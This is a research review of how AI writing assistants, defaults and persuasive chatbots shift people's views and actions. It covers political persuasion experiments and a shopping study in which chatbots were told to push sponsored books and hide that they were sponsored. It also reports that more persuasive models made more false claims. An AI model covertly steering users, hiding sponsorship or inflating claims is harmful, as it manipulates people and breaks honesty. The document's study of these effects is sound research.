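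Even the changed impressions may not show a lasting change of mind. While rating the candidates, participants could see their own evaluations but not the résumés. Someone who had just accepted the suggestion "takes charge too much" could reread it before scoring Jennifer's warmth, and might have mistaken it for a fact from her résumé. As in the 2023 experiment, the assistant had a much clearer effect on what people wrote than on what they thought afterwards.

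### Ordinary assistants

The experiments on social issues measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they can't show whether the shift lasts for weeks. Jakesch and colleagues called the shift "likely transient" when they assessed the risk to their participants. They also pointed out that people use real assistants repeatedly, which might add to the effect. No experiment described here has tested either possibility.

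The researchers also slanted the assistants on purpose. An ordinary assistant may lean towards some views, but it has no hidden instruction to return to one side after every sentence. GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for an opinion, and an assistant that does this would mostly reinforce what those writers already think. It might have more influence on people who begin with a neutral phrase and wait to see what it suggests.

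The length of the completions matters as well. Two sentences, or even 24 words, can hold a whole argument, while many phone keyboards offer one word at a time. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of word-by-word suggestions and gender bias, cites earlier evidence that longer suggestions may have more effect on the opinions people express. These results therefore apply better to assistants that draft sentences than to predictive keyboards. They apply differently to search suggestions, which help people choose what to look up.

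The models in these experiments are all much less capable than those available in late 2026. A newer model might write more convincing completions, or match them so closely to the writer's own view that they barely shifted it. Many people now also ask a chatbot to draft or revise whole texts, which skips the sentence-by-sentence process that Bhat and colleagues observed. People who edit a finished draft may do less of the elaboration that self-persuasion requires. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines this kind of help but focuses on how readers perceive the writers and their opinions.

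Changing the interface might protect writers better than warning them. Bhat and colleagues propose showing completions inside the text only once the writer's direction is clear, and putting suggestions that could change the argument in a sidebar with several alternatives. The assistant in the hiring experiment already worked partly this way, offering three short phrases at a time and only when asked, yet people accepted most of what it offered. They had to request suggestions at least eight times, so they may have relied on the assistant more than they would have at work. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before using AI, which at least ensures that the first idea is his.

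## Defaults, which change choices more clearly than beliefs

A writer has to accept an AI assistant's suggestion before it enters her text, but a default takes effect even if nobody looks at it. Defaults can therefore change many recorded choices without changing anyone's beliefs.

### Organ donation and retirement saving

Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when they were donors unless they opted out and 79% when there was no default.

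Compared with the neutral question, the donor default raised the share of people who agreed to donate by only 3 percentage points, while the non-donor default lowered it by 37. Most of these people were apparently willing to donate when asked directly, and the non-donor default kept many of them from saying so.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Consent rates were below 30% in the four opt-in countries and between 86% and almost 100% in the seven opt-out countries. These figures are weak evidence of people's opinions, because people under an opt-out law count as consenting even if they have never thought about donation. The countries also differ in other ways, such as their public education programmes.

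Retirement saving is the other classic case. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), Madrian and Shea found in 2001 that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when joining was the default, compared with 50% when it wasn't.

An employee who was automatically enrolled in a pension plan might stay because leaving takes effort. She might also take the enrolment as a recommendation from her employer. Or the plan might become her reference point, so that leaving feels like giving up a pension she already has rather than gaining take-home pay.

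*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) tested these three explanations by having two trained coders rate how far each was likely to apply in earlier experiments. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like recommendations or like the status quo. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the experiments varied it much. Real policies do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then began to require a notarised statement. The ratings are also the coders' guesses about what participants thought, so this is fairly weak evidence about the mechanisms.

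### The average effect of a default

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, in a meta-analysis. The average effect of defaults was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, uptake was 27 percentage points higher with an opt-out default than with an opt-in one.

Both averages compare two opposing defaults, much like comparing two search rankings that favour different candidates. If a neutral question would have given a result in between, each default moved choices by about 14 points on average. The two effects can be very unequal, as the organ donation experiment shows.

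The results also varied widely. Defaults clearly shifted choices in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 datasets, had no clear effect in ten and clearly shifted choices in the opposite direction in two. They had more influence on consumer choices and probably less on environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that people care less about what they buy, which would fit the finding that search rankings have most influence on people with weak preferences.

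Defaults also looked strong compared with other nudges. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies of nudges, including reminders, simpler information and comparisons with neighbours. The average effect across all nudges was 0.43 after the researchers corrected their data, while the average for defaults alone was 0.62 before that correction.

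### How selective publication inflates an average

These averages may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a trial that finds a clear effect. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared nudge trials in academic journals with all the trials, published or not, run by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. Nudges raised take-up of whatever they encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials.

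To see how selection could produce such a gap, suppose a nudge really raises take-up by 1.4 points and many teams test it. Each team has about 480 people in each nudged group, which is typical of the journal trials.

1. The teams get different results by chance. Some find no effect or a small fall, and others find a rise of 5 or 6 points.
2. In a trial of this size, the rise has to reach about 4.4 points to count as statistically significant. Only about one team in 11 gets such a result.
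3. If journals publish only those trials, the published average is about 5.5 points, almost four times the true effect, even though every team reported its results honestly.

Larger samples mostly prevent this. The typical government trial had about 10,000 people in each nudged group, enough to detect a 1.4-point effect almost every time, so few trials would fail and be left out through selective publication.

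The journal results fit this account. Papers whose best result just passed the usual threshold for significance outnumbered those that just missed it by more than four to one. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result had only about a 10% chance of publication. Correcting for this lowers the journal average to 3.2 points, though the estimate is imprecise. In the 2022 version of the paper, they attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, the journal trials involved more face-to-face contact, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

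However, DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of the main analysis that produced the 1.4-point average. Only one government trial had tested a default change, because the nudge units could rarely make one.

### Whether defaults survive the correction

In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data that Mertens and colleagues collected. They combined several statistical models of how studies might be selected for publication, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. The table compares their results with those of Jachimowicz and colleagues, with 95% intervals in brackets.

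| Type of nudge | Source | Average effect (d) | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | Maier and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Changes to information | Maier and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Help with following through on intentions | Maier and colleagues | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Changes to how options are arranged, including defaults | Maier and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
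| Defaults alone | Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.80 (0.65 to 0.96) |

The evidence was strongest for the category that includes defaults, but the data were still about equally likely whether or not these nudges had an average effect. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise result from each study, the corrected average rose to 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely with an effect as without one. The category also covers changes to the range of options and to the effort they require, so these results can't show whether defaults alone have an effect.

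Jachimowicz and colleagues used an older correction called *trim and fill*. Without selection, results should scatter evenly around the average, so the method fills any gap on one side with estimated missing studies. It added eight studies with large effects, which is why the corrected average went up. The method is unreliable when true effects vary as much as they do here. But *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied it to nudges in general, and the average fell from 0.43 to 0.08. The method can therefore detect the usual kind of selection, and it found no sign of it among the default studies.

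Selection might even work in reverse for defaults. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, suggest that many researchers don't run or publish experiments on defaults because everyone already knows that they work. They also doubt that a single average for all nudges means anything. The largest effect in the data came from a cafeteria experiment in which customers ate more pasta when the portions were bigger, and one of its researchers says it didn't involve a nudge.

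Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) also objects that the corrections assume true effects are spread evenly around their average, so an average near zero implies that about half of all nudges backfire. Yet 91% of the recorded effects were positive. Either researchers hid many failures, or most nudges have small positive effects and a few have large ones, and the data can't show which. Using only the positive results, Replication Index estimates an average effect of 0.37 after correction. That estimate leaves out the failures, so it's too high as a forecast for an untested nudge, but it counts against the idea that all nudges are useless.

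Defaults probably do survive correction better than other nudges, but 0.68 is an uncertain estimate of their effect. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their scepticism, but they cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this and offer no new estimate. *The Limits of Defaults* reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. Looking at behaviour change more broadly, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) combined 269 meta-analyses in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* and found a small average effect of 0.17, which fell to 0.06 after correction.

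### Whether people believe what the default implies

All these averages measure what people chose or did. A default could also change beliefs if people read it as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*, tested this in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They found that a policymaker's choice of default can reveal their attitude, and that people take the default as a recommendation, which accounts for part of its effect.

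Here the default changes what people believe about the policymaker. An employee may conclude that her company thinks she should save, and then decide that saving is wise, as she might if a friend gave her the same advice. Or she may follow the recommendation without forming her own opinion.

Implied recommendations can't fully explain why defaults work, because defaults also change choices without them. *Default as advice?* describes an experiment in which 1,076 people in the Netherlands made hypothetical decisions about how their pension fund should invest and handle interest-rate risk. Between 45% and 50% chose a given option when nothing was preselected. Preselecting it raised that share by 19 to 28 percentage points, or by 11 to 22 points when the researchers removed the implied advice.

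In *Default pull*, participants chose from a list of amounts of money to give away. The computer preselected whichever amount was at the top, apparently by accident, so the default carried no recommendation. Changing the default still changed the average gift by as much as 17% of the money available. The researchers say their design also rules out effort, inattention and a dislike of losses as explanations. Defaults can apparently change choices even when people have no reason to think better of the default option.

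Experiments on recycled water give more direct evidence about attitudes. Some people faced a default that favoured recycled water, and others watched a short educational video. Both greatly increased acceptance, including enrolment in a hypothetical recycled water programme. The video also improved knowledge and brought people's attitudes and intentions into line with their choices. The defaults led to choices that didn't match people's attitudes, with participants saying they were worried about the water or intended to protest. The default and the video would have seemed about equally persuasive if the experiments had measured only enrolment.

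A default may still change attitudes indirectly, by getting people to try something. In two experiments with more than 1,000 people each, a default led participants to complete a longer questionnaire. The default still affected which questionnaire they chose a day later, when neither was preselected. The researchers found that a changed attitude towards the task may partly explain this. In a third experiment, a default that favoured healthier food had no such lasting effect. People learn how tedious a questionnaire is by filling it in, but they may learn very little from choosing a healthier food once.

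### Telling people about the default

Defaults seem to work even when people are told about them. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications that compared disclosed nudges with undisclosed ones. About 88% of the 117 effects came from defaults. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones (a standardised difference of 0.12, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.23). Disclosure had no detectable effect on people's intentions or on what they thought of the nudge and its source.

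The small advantage for disclosure may not be real. Correcting for publication bias gave estimates from −0.09 to 0.40, depending on the method, and the advantage disappeared in studies that also included a group without a nudge. Some disclosures asked participants to help the researchers, which would encourage them to comply. Almost all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory, with little at stake. Still, the evidence suggests that disclosure doesn't weaken defaults much in such settings.

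The labels on biased search results did reduce the shift in votes, but they also directed people to pages from the other side. Telling someone that a default is meant to encourage donation gives her no reason against donating, and it makes the implied recommendation explicit. A disclosure that revealed a conflict of interest might work more like the search labels. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research by Tannenbaum and others in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them.

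### Defaults set by AI assistants

An AI assistant can preselect an option, fill in a whole plan, or act unless someone stops it. The resident from the earlier example might ask an assistant to deal with the city's consultation on the congestion charge. It could show her the form with "I support the plan" ticked, draft a full response in favour, or tell her it will submit one at six o'clock unless she objects.

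Jachimowicz and colleagues stopped collecting studies in May 2017, so their average describes defaults on forms and websites and may not carry over to assistants like this one. Of the three mechanisms, the implied recommendation could be stronger with an assistant, because people often go to one for advice and may assume that it has considered their interests. It would probably be weaker for someone who suspected that a sponsor had paid for the preselection.

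An assistant's default could take more or less effort to change than a ticked box. Unticking a box takes one click, while replacing a complete travel plan could mean comparing flights and hotels again. But a good assistant can revise the whole plan after one sentence of complaint. A detailed draft may also become the reference point, so that the resident considers which parts to change but not whether she wants to support the charge at all.

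Choices and beliefs differ most sharply when the assistant acts unless stopped. If the resident misses the message, the city receives a response in her name that she has neither read nor agreed with. Counting submitted responses would make the assistant look highly persuasive. To find out whether it had changed her mind, researchers would have to ask her separately what she thinks of the charge and compare her answer with those of people whose assistant had left the form blank. They could also let her choose again with nothing preselected, to see whether she still supported the plan when doing nothing no longer counted as a yes.

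## Chatbots that argue openly for a position

Unlike a default, a chatbot that argues for the congestion charge tries to change the resident's mind.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an influential early experiment, found that talking to a language model weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still there two months later. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that models can also talk people into believing conspiracy theories. The larger experiments since 2024 have mostly been about politics.

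### The largest experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 0 to 100 scale, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight persuasion strategies at random. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

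On average, the chatbots moved people 9.4 points towards the position they argued for, and moved those who initially disagreed 15.2 points. These figures measure attitudes and don't show which factual beliefs changed.

Some participants read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. A message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. The message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. The remaining third may not all come from the back-and-forth, since the average conversation lasted nine minutes and probably contained far more material than the message. Search results and AI summaries can also deliver 200 words of argument, so much of a chatbot's effect isn't specific to chatbots.

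*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive conversations nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Its experiments were smaller, and a small sample can easily miss a three-point gain, so the two results may be compatible.

### Voters and presidential candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates, instead of policies, in the United States, Canada and Poland. Brief chats moved voters towards the candidate they liked less in all three countries, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point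 scale, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were larger.

David Rand, who worked on both this project and the British one, told Scientific American that the results go against the usual view that political opinions are very hard to change. The American result fits that view better than the British ones do. By late 2024, most Americans had a firm opinion of Trump, while people had probably rarely thought about many of the 707 British issues.

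### Paid and forewarned participants

Participants in these experiments were paid, and few people seek out a chatbot that will argue with them about politics. This limits how far the results apply to everyday life, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between groups, because the control group took part on the same terms.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that their participants could leave after two rounds of messages and still receive their fee, yet they continued for seven on average. That suggests the conversations held their interest, but it is weaker evidence about people who have not set aside time for a survey. Participants in a later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, typically chatted for 14 minutes, and the researchers concede that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside paid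 research.

Two essays give broader reasons for doubt. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's influence on a population depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to read little political news even as AI use spreads, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. No experiment described here measured how many people would choose to debate politics with a chatbot.

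People may not have to seek out a chatbot that argues for a position, though. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The resident might ask a chatbot how the charge works and get an answer that favours it, without having chosen to hear a case for one side.

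Campaign chatbots may also annoy people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and the UK to imagine that a human campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about a political issue. It reports that people reacted less favorably when the contact was meant to persuade them, and also when it came from AI. They may respond differently to a real message that interests them.

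Experiments also differ in how much they tell people about the chatbot's purpose. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. Participants in the 14-minute conversations didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people first saw a card disclosing its intent and exact instructions. The researchers deliberately chose 60 issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive, which left more room for a reduction.

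Warnings did not stop slanted writing assistants from shifting people's views, and disclosing defaults hardly reduced their effect. Reading a chatbot's instructions may help people more, because the instructions state which position it will argue for, so people know what to be sceptical about.

### Size, training, prompts and personal details

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot more persuasive. The table shows how much each change added, in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

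| Change | Models | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | All | 1.6 |
| Newer version of about the same size | GPT-4o, March 2025 vs August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best | Open models | 2.3 |
| The same selection of replies | Commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations | Open models | 0.3 (not significant) |
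| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | All | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal details | All | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones when the researchers had trained both for conversation in the same way. Size had no clear effect among commercial models, which developers train further using undisclosed methods. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

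Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's view. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to shift the person's view most. They report in the 2025 preprint that this raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not stop a small group from building a persuasive chatbot.

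Personal details added surprisingly little, only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Some models received the participant's first rating and her reasons for it, and others were also trained to use facts such as age and party. All the chatbots could read what people typed, so the comparison measures what extra details add to a conversation that already responds to the participant. It doesn't show that answering the resident's own objection is pointless.

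The most effective strategy was to tell the model to provide facts and evidence. This moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a style of conversation that canvassers use to change attitudes), did worse than this basic instruction. Both might work better when a person uses them, especially if people find a chatbot's empathy unconvincing.

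### Comparisons with advertisements and skilled people

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. In August 2025, they showed some Americans a 30- to 60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges, and had others discuss the policy with a chatbot that took the same side. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

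Chatbots that argued against raising the minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points. A technical fault left the video for this issue blank, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. These figures count people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so they aren't directly comparable with changes in average agreement.

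The chatbot conversations also took much longer than the one-minute video. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. On immigration, the video had about two thirds of the chatbots' effect, so it was probably more persuasive per minute.

A second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models and had each one argue against the participant's existing view. Relative to the control group, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side, GPT-5 moved 15.6%, Gemini 3 moved 14.7% and Grok 4 moved 11.8%. The averages across issues are imprecise, but Claude also came first and Grok last when Chen and colleagues looked at each issue separately.

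Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues set a harder test by comparing AI models with skilled human persuaders in text conversations. Their models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than those in the other attitude experiments. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

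| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. It made them write longer messages with more facts, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people did better than the average AI.

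The 13 points are not good evidence that models have improved since the earlier British experiments, because the debaters had picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive, and every model was told to use facts, the instruction that had worked best before. The result also covers only text conversations between strangers. A friend who drives into the city every day might persuade the resident more easily, particularly in person.

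### Why the number of claims seems to matter

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. They measured the amount of information by counting the checkable claims in each conversation. "The charge will apply from 7am to 6pm" counts as one, while "we owe it to our children" doesn't.

Strategies that produced more claims also tended to shift people's views more. Across the eight strategies, the correlation was 0.77, and each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more agreement. With so few strategies, the correlation is very uncertain (interval 0.09 to 0.99). But the number of claims also accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across everything the researchers tested, and 75% among commercial models.

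The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Selecting the most persuasive reply added only about 1.2 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.3 points each, those claims would produce a gain of about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3 points. The selected replies must have been more persuasive for other reasons too, perhaps because they were clearer or more relevant. The researchers also randomly assigned instructions rather than the number of claims, and an instruction to use evidence may change a message's tone and length as well.

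Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues came closer to a direct test by slowing an AI down to human speed. The models normally replied in under a second with about 294 words. The slowed version took about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words, much like the debaters. The number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

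People's ratings of the conversation fit this explanation. Ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 or 7. But the researchers changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the effect of each is unclear. The slowed AI also kept roughly 70% of its effect with a third of the claims, so later claims seem to add much less than early ones.

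A long list of claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong without weighing each point, which would be much less like rational persuasion. The experiments can't yet distinguish between these possibilities.

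Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to provide information and found that it did not make the chatbots more persuasive overall. In their second experiment, it raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. They also had a language model rate the conversations, and attitudes did not change more in those that relied more on sources and numbers.

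Calls to action, such as urging the person to sign a petition, had the strongest association with attitude change. But a chatbot may suggest a petition only after someone seems to agree, in which case the agreement would explain the call to action. The rating for sources and numbers also doesn't measure how many claims the chatbot made. Even so, the sharp drop for GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the idea that more information always helps. The two experiments covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the British experiments, so the instruction may work better on some topics than others.

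Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts by forbidding the model to use them. They also concluded that information makes chatbots more persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban could make a model worse at conversation in general.

### Less accurate when more persuasive

If chatbots persuade by making many claims, the accuracy of those claims matters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 chatbot claims, after confirming that its ratings mostly agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate.

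The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. Selecting the most persuasive replies lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Training on examples of persuasive conversations raised accuracy by almost 5 points but didn't make the models more persuasive.

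The researchers estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined all the most persuasive options. It would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30%). The average chatbot made 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points, so this was a weak test. The full set of conversations provides better evidence. Across them, false claims had no extra association with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

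False claims don't seem to put people off either. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). When a chatbot gives many statistics, the resident is unlikely to stop and check them.

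The trade-off isn't inevitable, because some models in those experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. But in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the 2025 experiments, Vargiu and Nai warn of models "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". If a model has more information about one candidate than another, its errors may favour one side even when nobody intends it.

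### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained a month after people had talked to GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, about ten months after most of them had taken part. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

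One conversation therefore still has a small effect after most of a year. People who talk to chatbots regularly might be influenced again before the earlier effect fades, but these experiments didn't test repeated conversations about the same issue over months.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what they think researchers want to hear. This is a good argument for the 1.9 points that remained, but it applies less to the other 11, some of which could have come from people wanting to be agreeable straight after a conversation. Forgetting is a simpler explanation for most of the decline, since few people remember 37 claims for ten months.

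### Attitudes and political action

Campaigns usually want people to act, and changing their attitudes may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK that measured both attitudes and actions. Chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform, child poverty and facial recognition. A signature counted only if the participant opened a separate website, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. The chatbots made their arguments openly, but the researchers had told them not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone.

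In the first experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control conversation on a neutral topic. People also gave an extra 4.9% of their bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. In the second experiment, run in March 2026 with newer models and different strategies, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, a fairly small change in attitude compared with the large change in behaviour.

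The researchers found that the chatbots that changed attitudes most did not tend to get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues describe the two effects as uncorrelated, but that is a little too strong for so few data points. With 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and the range is wider with eight. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which makes any relationship hard to detect.

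The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Providing facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine every strategy. In both experiments, chatbots that people said taught them more also changed attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not get more signatures.

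The chatbots changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. If the resident already likes the congestion charge but hasn't sent in the consultation form, a chatbot can get her to send it without changing her opinion. If she opposes the charge, it may soften her view without getting her to send the form.

A chatbot can also outdo professionals at prompting action. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p. The AI again used facts, this time about what a donation would achieve. When the researchers offered people a new bonus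 four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than people who had never heard the appeal.

These actions were small commitments. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donation came out of money that the researchers had just given participants. A short conversation may have much less effect on bigger commitments, such as changing a vote or paying for a monthly subscription.

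## A shopping experiment that tested placement and persuasion side by side

Experiments on rankings and on chatbots have mostly used different topics, participants and outcomes, so they can't show directly whether position or argument has more influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University tested both in the same task. They had 2,012 American eBook readers choose a book through a search page or a chatbot, and varied how each promoted sponsored titles.

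### Five ways to promote a book

Participants chose from a catalogue of 5,495 popular books that cost $7.40 on average. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and treated them as sponsored. No advertiser had paid, and the sponsored books were on average no better or more relevant than the rest. Someone who ignored the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, which served as the baseline without a separate control group.

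About 400 people shopped in each of five conditions:

- *Search placement*: a search page listed ten books at a time, with the two sponsored ones at the top and no label.
- *Chat placement*: a chatbot recommended five books at a time in a row that people could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, and all the books kept their original catalogue descriptions.
- *Chat persuasion*: the chatbot wrote its own description of each book. Its instructions were to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never reveal that it was sponsored.
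- *Labelled persuasion*: the chatbot pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning beforehand that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books.
- *Concealed persuasion*: the chatbot had to favour the sponsored book so subtly that nobody would suspect it, and to describe all the books at similar length.

Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of early 2026, assigned at random. Three were American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b).

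Participants could swap their book for $1, and decided about this both before and after the researchers told them which books were sponsored. Before learning that, they also said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. (For logistical reasons, participants who kept their book eventually received its price in cash, but nobody knew that during the experiment.)

### Persuasion had a much larger effect than position

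| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Points above chance | Detection accuracy | Kept the book | Change after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.4 | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 6.8 | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 41.2 | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.5 | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 20.7 | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

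Putting sponsored books at the top of the search page raised the share of people who chose one by 2.4 percentage points, which chance could explain (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 6.5). Putting the books first in the chatbot's row raised the share by 6.8 points (2.5 to 11.2). The two results don't differ reliably, so there is no clear sign that a chatbot makes placement more effective.

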